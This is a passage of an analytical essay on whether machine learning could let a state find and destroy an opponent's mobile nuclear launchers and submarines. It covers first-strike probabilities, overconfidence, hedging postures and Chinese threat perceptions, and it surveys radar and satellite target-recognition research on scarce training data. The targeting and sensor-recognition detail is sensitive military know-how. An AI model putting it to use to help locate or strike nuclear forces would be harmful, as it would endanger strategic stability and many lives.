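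The cost estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21–22 per cent on administration and sales. Even if AI did all of this work for nothing, the companies would still have to make and launch the product, which accounts for 31–51 per cent of spending. That share would have to shrink by two-thirds to four-fifths for total spending to fall to a tenth. Pimpale replies that components are overpriced too. For example, a device that a satellite uses to find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. Some savings of this kind seem likely, but claiming a tenfold reduction across whole weapon systems goes much further than claiming that AI can take over engineers' desk work.

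The argument that AI would let the attacker move faster than the defender has a similar difficulty. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the case, Pimpale estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to turn its advantage in AI into a usable first strike. He accepts that the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the attacker to counter each measure even faster. He also accepts that the need for experiments would eventually limit how fast even a perfect AI researcher could work. If half of a four-year project is design and the other half is testing and construction, instant design still leaves two years. The attacker in his scenario has to launch large satellite constellations and perhaps 100,000 interceptors into space. The defender's nets and tunnels need little new design, so a lag in AI would delay them less.

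To find submarines, he proposes radar satellites that look for wakes on the surface, laser satellites that might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones. The satellites would reveal a submarine only occasionally, so the attacker would need the drones to follow it continuously, and these still operate poorly on their own.

Pimpale's most serious challenge to relying on the limits of machine learning is that an attacker might not have to search for most of the launchers. Russia and China keep them in garrisons in peacetime, at fixed and known locations. A surprise attack could hit them there, so a detector's poor recall would matter very little. The defender could avoid this by keeping more launchers dispersed, but that is expensive and creates risks of accident or theft. The nuclear taboo would be less of an obstacle for a conventional attacker, but the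 silos would be harder to destroy and the submarines at sea would remain.

### How much the attacker has to destroy

Long and Green note that an attacker does not have to destroy everything if it can block or endure some retaliation. American planners have accepted this lower standard. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to the NSA's history, the attacks had to destroy at least 50–75 per cent of the Soviet force. To achieve this, finding, identifying, tracking and striking would each have to work 84–93 per cent of the time if all four were equally reliable, far less often than a disarming strike on 50 launchers would require.

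Missile defence further lowers the standard that a first strike must meet. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success. Suppose again that the attacker destroys each of 50 launchers with a probability of 90 per cent, so that five survive on average. If it fires four interceptors at each surviving missile and their failures are independent, each missile has a 4 per cent chance of getting through (0.45⁴). The chance that no missile gets through rises from 0.5 per cent to about 81 per cent.

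This calculation probably overstates how well the defence would work. All four interceptors aimed at a warhead may miss for the same reason, and if each of the five missiles carried three warheads, the attacker would need 60 interceptors. The remaining risk of losing at least one city, about one in five, would deter most leaders, though it might not deter one who was convinced that the opponent was about to launch anyway.

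A smaller arsenal also helps the attacker. The table leaves out missile defence and again assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'.

| Launchers | Chance that none survives if the attacker destroys each with 90% probability | Success rate needed per launcher to be 95% sure of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 200 | practically zero | 99.97% |

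Facing a small arsenal helps an attacker surprisingly little if it insists on near-certainty, because destroying all of even five launchers then requires a 99 per cent success rate against each. It helps a lot if the attacker is willing to gamble, since a force with better than even odds of destroying all five launchers has practically no chance of disarming an opponent with 200.

South Korea is preparing for conventional counterforce against North Korea's small nuclear arsenal. It has no nuclear weapons and fears that the United States might one day abandon it. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) describes South Korea's plan to hit the North's missiles if an attack seems imminent, intercept any that North Korea still fires, and strike the North's leaders in retaliation. The South Korean government planned to spend almost $28 billion on these forces in 2020–2024,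 up from about $7 billion in its plan for 2016–2020.

Bowers and Hiim doubt that South Korea could be sure of destroying North Korea's arsenal, and note that North Korea is already making its missiles harder to hit. But they consider the threat "minimally credible", because North Korea's leaders cannot rule out that a strike would succeed. The plan may therefore help deter an attack even if it would fail in practice. This deterrent value is a good reason for South Korea to own the weapons, but it is not evidence that the weapons could find the launchers.

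### Technical and strategic premises

The case has several technical premises: sensors can watch the roads, analysts or software can recognise and track what the sensors record, AI can make military hardware far cheaper, and the attacker can adapt faster than the defender. Experiments and wartime experience can support or undermine each of them.

The others are strategic. They concern how many surviving warheads a leader would risk facing, whether the defender keeps its launchers in garrison, whether it would launch on warning, and whether anyone would start a war over a brief opportunity. A better detector might influence these decisions, but its test results cannot predict them.

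History is somewhat reassuring on the strategic side. Ludvik points out that it has always been doubtful whether small nuclear arsenals could survive an attack, and that stronger enemies have considered attacking them in crises, but none of those crises ended in a disarming strike. He credits the weaker side's conventional forces, along with alliances, norms and geography. But he also found that would-be attackers strongly preferred to use conventional weapons, which suggests that they would have one less reason to hold back if they believed a conventional strike would work.

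## The view that unreliable systems are the danger

Even a false belief that a conventional strike would work could start a war. Some analysts therefore worry less about whether machine learning can find hidden missiles than about what governments will do if they think it can. They can accept what Loss and Johnson wrote about scarce data and still expect AI to make nuclear war more likely.

A government that owns an unreliable system might overrate it and strike during a crisis. A rival government might protect itself in ways that make a hasty or accidental launch more likely, even if the owner never meant to attack.

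### A strike that seems good enough

Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the invented country's 50 mobile launchers, but the attacker's leaders believe the figure is 99 per cent. That error of only four percentage points leads them to think they have a 61 per cent chance of destroying the whole force, when the real chance is 8 per cent.

Neither figure would tempt a sane leader to strike in peacetime, but in a crisis the leader has to compare striking with waiting. Suppose that any retaliation counts as a disaster, and that waiting ends in disaster only if the opponent attacks first. Striking then looks better as soon as the opponent seems more likely to attack than the strike is to fail. The leader would have to put the chance of an enemy attack above 92 per cent on the real figures, but only above 39 per cent on the inflated ones.

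This leaves out a great deal, including how many warheads survive and what the strike does to everyone else. But it shows that overconfidence can change leaders' decision even if they don't think a strike is safe. An error of four points would be easy to make, since the system cannot list the launchers it has missed.

There is no public case of a government nearly attacking a nuclear arsenal because of faulty AI. The closest recent incident involved a ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relates a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report contained the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, which led the US military to prepare hurriedly to intercept the ship by force. Intercepting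 a ship is much less serious than a disarming strike, which many more people would examine first, and the claim that AI almost started a war is speculative. Even so, human supervision of the software did not prevent a false claim from prompting military preparations.

### How a threatened state might hedge

A state that doubts its second-strike force will survive can build more weapons or adopt launch on warning. It can keep warheads on its missiles instead of in separate storage, which saves time and avoids a journey that the attacker might notice. It can also let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, which is known as pre-delegation.

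All these measures make a first strike less attractive, but they all have drawbacks. Rivals may respond to a larger arsenal by adding weapons of their own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that some Americans are already pressing to deploy more warheads because of China's build-up. A missile with its warhead fitted is also easier to launch without permission.

Launch on warning makes the decision to fire depend on sensors that may be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave warning of incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. A government that planned to fire within minutes of a warning might not have waited for his judgement.

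The Soviet Union also developed an extreme form of pre-delegation called Perimeter. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. Neither system used machine learning, so fear can lead a state to adopt a dangerous posture even without AI.

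Some hedges, such as nets over roads and extra decoys, help a force survive without giving anyone less time to think. Overestimating the attacker's AI could therefore do little harm if it only led to more decoys, but a great deal if it led to pre-delegation.

The threatened state does not need proof before it hedges. Bowers and Hiim argue that doubt helps South Korea's plan deter the North, but the same doubt gives North Korean leaders a reason to delegate launch authority or fire early. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how such fears can reinforce each other. One side prepares to fire quickly because it fears a surprise attack, and the other sees the preparations and has more reason to strike first.

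Even the United States, which has the most advanced military AI, has considered hedging. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI study, cites a 2024 Livermore paper on threats to American missile submarines from AI, quantum computing and better sensors. The Livermore paper suggested that the United States explore putting some long-range missiles on road-mobile launchers. This hedge would be fairly safe but expensive, and the case for it did not require showing that anyone could find the submarines now.

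### Progress and belief

Michael Horowitz, one of the authors of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. His framework, which Horowitz (2026) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. He expects the relationship to pass through three stages:

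- In the automation bias period, users think the technology works better than it does. They rely on it too much and stop looking for errors.
- In the trust gap period, accidents and disappointments have lowered expectations while the technology has kept improving. Users now trust it less than they should.
- In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

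Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because armed forces might take chances in a crisis if they believed that AI gave them better surveillance than it did. His historical example of the second stage is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the war began. A nuclear power that similarly distrusted good software might fail to catch a false warning.

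On this view, the risk of accidents is greatest when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy software that still has serious faults. Very poor software is fairly safe because nobody deploys it, and very reliable software causes fewer accidents, so better technology does not steadily reduce the danger.

How much risk a government takes also depends on how secure it feels. Horowitz expects states confident in their second-strike forces to keep AI away from the most dangerous nuclear tasks. He expects states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. He adds that autocrats who distrust their officers may have another reason to prefer machines. If he is right, fear of counterforce could push the most vulnerable states to automate first.

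Horowitz acknowledges that the curve in his model is notional and that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability. Also, not all technologies go through a period of hype. DVD players, for instance, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them.

The framework fits early warning better than counterforce. Everyone is safer if everyone judges a warning system correctly, but a system that can find nearly all of a country's launchers endangers that country's deterrent even if nobody is overconfident about it. Horowitz recognises this problem and says that slower progress would be safer for uses of AI that really could threaten second-strike forces.

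His stages also describe one group of users at a time, and two governments may be at different stages. American officers might have learned from exercises that their detector misses launchers under nets, while Chinese officers, who cannot see the results, still assume it works. China would then hedge against an attack even though the Americans knew the detector's limits.

### What Chinese researchers have written

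The best public evidence about how a threatened state sees American AI comes from China. Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers in an article published on 23 November 2026. The researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). China has about 620 warheads, and the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed.

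Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China worries about an American strike as soon as a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that China has to consider whether, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation. Weakening retaliation in this way would be damage limitation rather than a disarming strike.

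Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is the most quoted figure, but it comes from a hypothetical scenario and concerns how fast Washington could decide, not whether American sensors can find a launcher.

A faster decision also matters less for long-range missiles than it seems to. If the missile still takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, the faster decision shortens the total delay by between a quarter and just over half. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would still cover 14 to 28 kilometres before the missile arrived. For an armed drone already overhead, the decision may be most of the delay, and the launcher would move only one kilometre in 90 seconds. The scenario is therefore more worrying if the attacker already has conventional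 weapons close to the launchers, which is difficult to achieve over China.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review documents fears and forecasts. It does not show that AI can locate China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and it contains no official statement from Beijing.

Saalman traces the same worry back to 2018, when Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng published a report at Tsinghua's Centre for International Security and Strategy. They argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers by making nuclear retaliation less credible, even if it remained possible. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased concern in China and Russia. They expected leaders to feel more pressure to strike first, or to build more dangerous weapons and perhaps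 deploy unsafe AI.

Chen and Zhu also wrote that a threatened state could defend itself by attacking the enemy's detection devices, using AI to mislead them or practising deception. Attacking a satellite in a crisis might look like the start of a war, whereas planting false signals need not. Chen and Zhu warned that these defences could themselves cause misjudgement and accidental escalation.

They were not entirely pessimistic. They suggested that better reconnaissance might give leaders more reliable information about each other, and that a country could harden its silos to preserve a second strike. Saalman also cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and arms control easier to verify.

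These writings are poor evidence of what American systems can do, because Saalman finds that Western publications inform much of the Chinese analysis. If a Chinese researcher repeats an American article's claim that AI will expose mobile launchers, the repetition adds no independent evidence. Optimistic Western writing could also contribute to the fear that proponents of the third view warn about, whether or not any working system exists.

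### Reasons to expect caution

The main objection, which Horowitz takes seriously, is that people who know a system's limits will be careful with it. Armed forces want their weapons to work and test them before use, and the difficulty of validating AI has slowed its adoption in the US military. Commanders also dislike giving up control over nuclear escalation. Horowitz expects an attacker to hesitate before striking mobile launchers because so many things could go wrong.

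Two Chinese military institutes also warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. Their warnings are some evidence against the idea that a worried state will rush to automate, although the people who publish warnings may not choose the systems.

The objection is more convincing when applied to engineers and testers than to heads of government. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. A president in a crisis could easily be such a person, and may hear a single estimate without the reservations. Promises to keep humans in control would not prevent this, because a human can still order a strike based on a bad estimate.

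The owner's caution also does little to reassure the opponent, who cannot observe it. The United States could announce that its detector often fails, but China would have good reason to suspect a trick.

A second objection is that states doubted their second-strike forces long before machine learning. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, notes that China has sought a credible second strike for decades. Xi Jinping began the present expansion about ten years ago, well before today's AI systems. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, report that over the past decade China has fielded more nuclear weapons, and more types of them, than ever before.

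AI is therefore unlikely to have started China's build-up, but it could prolong the build-up or make Beijing less willing to accept limits. The roughly 320 silos in China's northern deserts would make sense if China expects an attacker to find its mobile launchers and hit them with conventional weapons. They would also make sense if China wants protection against American missile defence, or if its leader simply wants a larger arsenal.

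### Telling overconfidence from caution

How a government handles errors would show a good deal about its confidence in the system. A cautious government would have an independent team hide launchers in exercises, count how many the system missed and report the result to leaders with a margin of error. After a failure, it would restrict the system until it understood the cause. An overconfident government would advertise speed instead of accuracy, cut the number of analysts who check the output and dismiss failures as exceptions. Purchases alone would prove little, because a government might buy the same software for damage limitation or for an ordinary war.

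War games could test whether overconfidence in a detector makes officials more likely to strike. Organisers could give several groups of officials the same crisis and the same detector, but describe its reliability differently. If the groups given an inflated figure struck more often, overconfidence would be a plausible cause of war. If most groups refused to strike unless the stated reliability was near certainty, the worry would look exaggerated. Players risk nothing in a game, however, so the results would be better evidence of differences between groups than of how often a real leader would strike.

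The useful evidence about a threatened state is what it changed and when. New decoys would show concern about survival, but fitting warheads in peacetime, rehearsing launch on warning or delegating authority would show the dangerous kind of hedging. Before attributing such a change to AI, analysts would also need to rule out missile defence, more accurate weapons and politics as causes. China's official policy is ambiguous. Liang (2026) reports that a November 2025 white paper repeated China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its arsenal at the minimum needed for security. Saalman notes that the same white paper describes work on early warning and rapid response, which China would need for launch on warning but could also use in other ways.

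Outsiders disagree on how many of the new silos are loaded. Liang cites US intelligence that a third of them hold missiles, which would be a little over 100, while SIPRI's estimate is "hundreds". Motives are harder to establish. Fiona Cunningham, who used Chinese military publications and more than 200 interviews for a book on China's strategy, said in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that open sources cannot reveal the country's war plans or what leaders were thinking when they made a choice.

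## Is there enough training data?

Loss and Johnson claim that a detector cannot learn to recognise launchers reliably because there are too few pictures of them. The three views disagree on this claim, but researchers can test it even if China's motives remain unclear. Published experiments support only part of it. Engineers have trained useful detectors with fewer than 100 real examples, and sometimes with none, but the targets in these experiments were in the open.

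### What is scarce

An attacker needs labelled images of launchers taken from above by the kind of sensor that will do the searching. The images must show launchers as they would look in a war, perhaps parked among trees under nets. Photographs from parades instead show clean vehicles from the side in good light. Loss and Johnson add that the available pictures may not cover every model of launcher.

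Each kind of sensor needs its own set of training images, because the same launcher looks different in a photograph, a heat image and a radar image. A launcher 22 metres long and 3 metres wide also covers only about 44 by 6 pixels in a satellite photograph with half-metre pixels. Excavators and road graders cover even fewer, and *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes them as particularly difficult to detect and classify.

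Radar needs the most training examples. Synthetic aperture radar, the usual kind for imaging, combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite receives along its path into one picture. Metal surfaces and corners appear as bright points, whose pattern can change when the vehicle turns slightly. The pattern also changes with the radar's frequency, the ground under the vehicle and the position of doors and turrets. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,160 images per vehicle, covering 720 directions at each of three downward angles. It simulates all of them because measuring so many combinations is impractical. The United States also cannot expect a Chinese missile brigade to position a launcher for such measurements.

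### Rarity and false alarms

Even with good images of launchers, the attacker will have far more images of everything else. In the hypothetical country, a detector that never reported a launcher would be right 99.95 per cent of the time, so Loss and Johnson expect training to favour detectors that miss launchers.

The effect is real. Suppose the training data contain 50 images of launchers and 100,000 of other vehicles, and the network has not yet learned to tell them apart. It gives every vehicle the same score *q*, meant as the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. A common measure of error, cross-entropy, then adds up to:

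*L* = −50 ln *q* − 100,000 ln(1 − *q*)

This total is lowest when *q* = 50/100,050, or about 0.0005. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the detector will never raise an alarm.

Engineers can keep the network from ignoring launchers by giving the rare examples more weight. If the program multiplies the error on each launcher by 2,000, the total error is lowest at *q* = 0.5. Resampling has much the same effect. It shows the network each launcher image 2,000 times as often, or leaves out most of the other vehicles. It is simpler to leave the training unchanged and lower the threshold for classifying a vehicle as a launcher from 0.5 to 0.0005.

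All these remedies increase false alarms. Weighting multiplies the detector's odds by 2,000, so a vehicle with a 1 per cent chance of being a launcher (odds of 1 to 99) gets a score of about 95 per cent (2,000 to 99). The detector then raises an alarm for any vehicle with at least about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a launcher, so among the weakest alarms, about 2,000 will be false for every real launcher.

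Class imbalance therefore doesn't force a detector to miss launchers, contrary to what Loss and Johnson suggest. But none of the remedies adds information. Training the network on the same photograph 2,000 times doesn't teach it what the launcher looks like from the other side.

### A search with 94 examples

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri used several of these remedies to search for air-defence sites along China's south-eastern coast. They had 94 satellite images of Chinese sites outside the search area. For each site, they added four images of ground five kilometres away, so one training image in five showed a site, a far higher proportion than in the search area.

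The team then mirrored, rotated and shifted the images and made black-and-white copies, which gave 9,504 versions of each. It also used transfer learning, which meant starting with a network that had already learned general visual patterns from 1.2 million ordinary photographs.

The best network averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy on images not used in training. This figure is the average of the share of sites it found and the share of other images it correctly rejected, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 50 per cent. For the real search, the team raised the detection threshold from 50 to 99 per cent to avoid an impractical number of false alarms.

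The search covered 88,640 square kilometres, cut into 19.7 million overlapping images. The network marked 9,278 of them, and a second program grouped neighbouring marks into 2,079 candidate locations. The area contained 16 real sites, and 15 were on the list. The network had recognised the other one, but the grouping program discarded it as an isolated mark. Precision was therefore:

15 / 2,079 ≈ 0.7 per cent

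People could still use the detector's list of candidate sites. Four novices went through it in 42 minutes on average and found 86 per cent of the sites. Three students with more experience had taken about 60 hours on average to search the area without the detector, and had found 85 per cent. But a munition that attacked the candidates without human review would have attacked the wrong place more than 99 times in 100.

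The experiment also suggests that having relevant examples can matter more than having many. The same type of network averaged 96.4 per cent when the team trained and tested it on about 2,200 sites from around the world. Chinese sites resemble one another, which made them easier to learn but also made the test easier.

Fixed sites are much easier to find than moving vehicles. A typical air-defence site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a central command position, and this layout stays in place between satellite passes. The team identified sites by their layout because the launchers were often elsewhere or hidden in nearby buildings. A ballistic-missile launcher parked in a forest has no such layout to identify it by.

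In a follow-up paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues also trained a detector on launchers, using 2,733 examples from known sites. It found 99.7 per cent of launchers in tests, and 97.5 per cent when they added similar-looking objects, such as missiles and empty pads, to the training and test images. They then ran this detector, along with others for pads and missiles, around each candidate site. Combining the results cut errors in the list of sites by more than 85 per cent without losing any of the 16 real sites.

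This shows that a detector can learn to recognise launchers from a few thousand examples, but this one did not have to search open country for them. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a 99 per cent accurate detector examining small overlapping images would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres.

### Simulated vehicles, real radar

An attacker without thousands of real examples can try to create synthetic ones. SpaceNews reported in 2022 that Orbital Insight was working on synthetic data under a contract with the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The company's chief executive named missile launchers as one of the rare objects that synthetic data could help find. He was selling the technology, so his optimism is not strong evidence that it works.

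In the best public tests, researchers train a network on simulated radar images and then score it on measured ones, often from MSTAR, a collection of airborne radar images from the 1990s. The standard MSTAR test covers ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer, but no ballistic-missile launcher. It has 3,203 test images, taken with the radar pointed 15 degrees below horizontal. Researchers who train on measured images normally use another 3,671, taken at 17 degrees.

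In 2019, the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, which pairs about 1,300 measured images with simulated ones. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the simulated ground in SAMPLE is a uniform random surface whose echoes differ noticeably from those of real ground.

Even so, networks trained on SAMPLE's simulated images have identified almost 95 per cent of its measured ones. This result makes the networks look better than they are. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that SAMPLE's makers simulated the exact vehicles that the radar had measured. They also shifted the measured images to line up with the simulated ones, which nobody could do for a target without a matching simulation. Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable test.

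Camus and most of his colleagues work for the French company Scalian, and the others for the French defence ministry, which helped to fund the research. Their own experiments are more realistic. They took one three-dimensional model of each vehicle from the internet and did not adjust it to match the vehicles in MSTAR. During training, they randomly varied the image resolution, the background, the noise and the vehicle's position. They compared two simulators. MOCEM identifies the shapes that produce the strongest echoes, and Salsa traces the paths of radar waves as they bounce.

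The following year the team studied how reflections between the vehicle and the ground affect recognition. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) covers simulated surfaces from tarmac to very rough ground. A single graphics card produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes, and 648,000 images, with 30 variations of the ground, in less than four hours.

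The table gives the accuracy of the team's networks on the measured MSTAR images. None of the networks was trained on measured images.

| Year | Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | MOCEM | 80.6% |
| 2025 | Salsa | 86.4% |
| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa together | 87.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, flat ground | 79.4% |
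| 2026 | Salsa, nine rough surfaces | 87% |

These results weaken the claim that a shortage of real images makes recognition impossible. An attacker could build a three-dimensional model of a launcher from parade photographs and simulate as many radar images as it liked. But simulated data still differ from real data. Leaving a single physical effect out of the simulation lowered performance by about nine percentage points, and a simulator's designers may not know which effects they have left out.

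Suppose a detector trained in this way had an 87 per cent chance of recognising each of the invented country's 50 launchers. It would miss six or seven on average. If the misses were independent, the chance of recognising all 50 would be about one in 1,000, even with perfect sensors.

Many of the errors are also between vehicles that look alike, where an attacker would least want them. In the 2025 experiment, the network trained on both simulators mistook 20.4 per cent of T-72 tank images for the older T-62, which is similar in size and shape. Treating the two as one type raised overall accuracy to 92 per cent. An attacker who wanted to destroy tanks of any kind could accept that, but a missile launcher may resemble a heavy civilian lorry, and an attacker must be able to tell those two apart.

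MSTAR also leaves out the most difficult part of the search, which is telling whether a bright patch in a forest is a vehicle at all. Every test image contains one of the ten vehicles, so the test measures only how well the network tells them apart and gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary countryside. Camus and colleagues also believe that all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field. In 2025 the team said it had achieved similar results on other measured data that the people training the networks had not seen, with different vehicles and a different radar, but it gave no figures.

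A detection model needs training images with realistic surroundings. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes creating such images by inserting simulated vehicles at random positions in measured radar scenes. An attacker could insert simulated launchers into its own radar images of the opponent's territory, which are much easier to collect than images of real launchers.

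### Learning from unlabelled images

Satellites produce far more images than anyone can label. One common way to use the unlabelled images is to hide parts of each one and train a network to fill in what is missing. To do this, the network has to learn something about the shapes and textures of the scene. Engineers then train the network further on a smaller set of labelled examples for the actual task.

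Radar researchers have adopted the method. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *SAMBA* that a shortage of labelled data severely limits the practical use of radar target recognition. They choose which parts of the image to hide according to how objects scatter radar waves, and report that this improves learning from few examples. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes pretraining on 17 radar collections, including 68,091 images from the large vehicle dataset introduced in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025).

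In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) of the Air Force Research Laboratory tested whether radar researchers could use the most powerful general image models as they are. The models had trouble picking out the features that distinguish one radar target from another, but further training on unlabelled radar images helped a great deal. The resulting models significantly outperformed SARATR-X, previously the best model pretrained on radar, though Inkawhich concluded that the field still has "a long way to go".

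A later experiment shows how pretraining can go wrong. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) compares SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The experimenters trained both networks to recognise vehicles, then removed the vehicles from the images. SARATR-X correctly identified the missing vehicle 4 to 6 percentage points more often, apparently because it had learned more about the ground that each type of vehicle happened to stand on.

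This shortcut does not help when the vehicle moves somewhere else. In a test with new scenery, SARATR-X identified only 16.8 per cent of the vehicles, about 6 percentage points fewer than the network pretrained on photographs. Removing the background raised this to only 26.1 per cent. The experiment covered one radar model and one way of training it, so newer models may do better. But it shows that 180,000 images of other things are no substitute for pictures of the target in the right surroundings. For launchers, those surroundings are the forests and roads where they would hide in a war, and the attacker may never have seen them there.

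### Six examples

Martinson (2021), in *Training Rare Object Detection in Satellite Imagery With Synthetic GAN Images*, tried to find rare objects in satellite photographs with only six labelled examples. He made images from three-dimensional models and used a generative adversarial network to make them look more real. In such a system, one network produces images while another is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

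Adding these synthetic images to the training data made no significant difference, but they were useful for deciding when to stop training and where to set the alarm threshold. With that threshold, Martinson halved the number of images people had to review while still finding 95 per cent of the targets. The synthetic images helped to reduce false alarms in this experiment, whereas Loss and Johnson had expected synthetic launcher images to increase them. The effect therefore depends on how engineers use the images.

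Halving the number of images helps someone labelling a new collection, but 95 per cent recall is far too low for a disarming strike.

A shortage of real examples also limits testing. If a detector finds all of *n* independent test launchers, the lowest recall consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Test launchers, all found | Recall the attacker can claim with 95% confidence |
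|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

A disarming strike on 50 launchers requires a detector that is 99.9 per cent reliable, and to demonstrate that reliability, the detector would have to find about 3,000 test launchers without a miss. Three thousand pictures of one launcher on one afternoon would not count, because they are not independent. Simulated launchers would not count either, because the test must check whether the detector works on real ones. Transfer learning and simulation can reduce the number of real examples needed for training, but they do little to reduce the number needed for this test.

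### Recording a submarine

Data on missile submarines are even harder to collect. Seawater absorbs radar waves almost at once and light within a fairly short distance, so navies search mainly with sound. They listen for machinery and propellers, or send out pulses and wait for an echo. The recordings depend on the submarine's speed and depth, and on how water temperature, salt and the seabed bend and scatter the sound, so the same submarine may sound different a week later in another part of the ocean.

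The recordings are also difficult to label. An analyst can often recognize a launcher in a satellite photograph by sight, but to label a faint hum as a particular submarine, the analyst usually has to know from another source that the submarine was there, for instance because a second submarine was following it. There are also few missile submarines to record; Britain and France have only four each. New classes are generally quieter than the ones they replace, so old recordings become less useful.

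The imbalance can be worse for submarines than for launchers. Suppose a navy divides an area of ocean into 10,000 patches and checks each one every hour for a single submarine. Only one check in 10,000 should raise an alarm, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 240 false alarms a day.

Some of the remedies for scarce radar data could help here. Engineers could pretrain a network on plentiful recordings of merchant ships and whales, and simulate the submarine's sound. But the simulation would need a good estimate of that sound, which the submarine's owner guards closely. A navy can record its own submarines as stand-ins, although an opponent's may sound different. Kallenborn imagined drones filming submarines at their base, but they would not record how the submarines sound on patrol.

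### What secret collections might contain

Governments probably have much better data than university researchers. Loss writes that American intelligence agencies almost certainly know more about how North Korea deploys its nuclear forces than the analysts who study commercial satellite images. MSTAR contains several Soviet-designed vehicles, which shows that the United States could obtain an opponent's ordinary military equipment and measure it from every side. It would have far more trouble doing this with a Chinese intercontinental missile launcher.

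Outsiders don't know how many labelled images of each launcher US agencies hold, which sensors took them, or whether the images show launchers away from their garrisons. They also don't know whether anyone has tested a detector on launchers that were missing from its training data. The scarcity of public images is therefore weak evidence that the United States lacks enough data to train a detector, but the secrecy is no evidence that it has enough.

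Even a very large secret collection would probably have a systematic gap, because analysts can label only the launchers they notice. If they overlook one under a net, the image stays in the collection as ordinary forest and trains the detector to ignore similar launchers. The same error makes the detector look better in tests than it is. If a collection contains 100 images of launchers, analysts noticed 80 of them, and the detector finds 76 of those 80 and none of the rest, its recall appears to be 95 per cent but is really 76 per cent.

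An agency can correct some of these labels later, for example if intercepted radio traffic reveals where a launcher was on the day of the photograph. It can also hide its own lorries or full-size models of launchers and photograph them from above. It can label these photographs correctly because it knows where the vehicles and models are, but they will prepare the detector only for the hiding methods the agency thought to try.

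## Does performance in tests carry over to the field?

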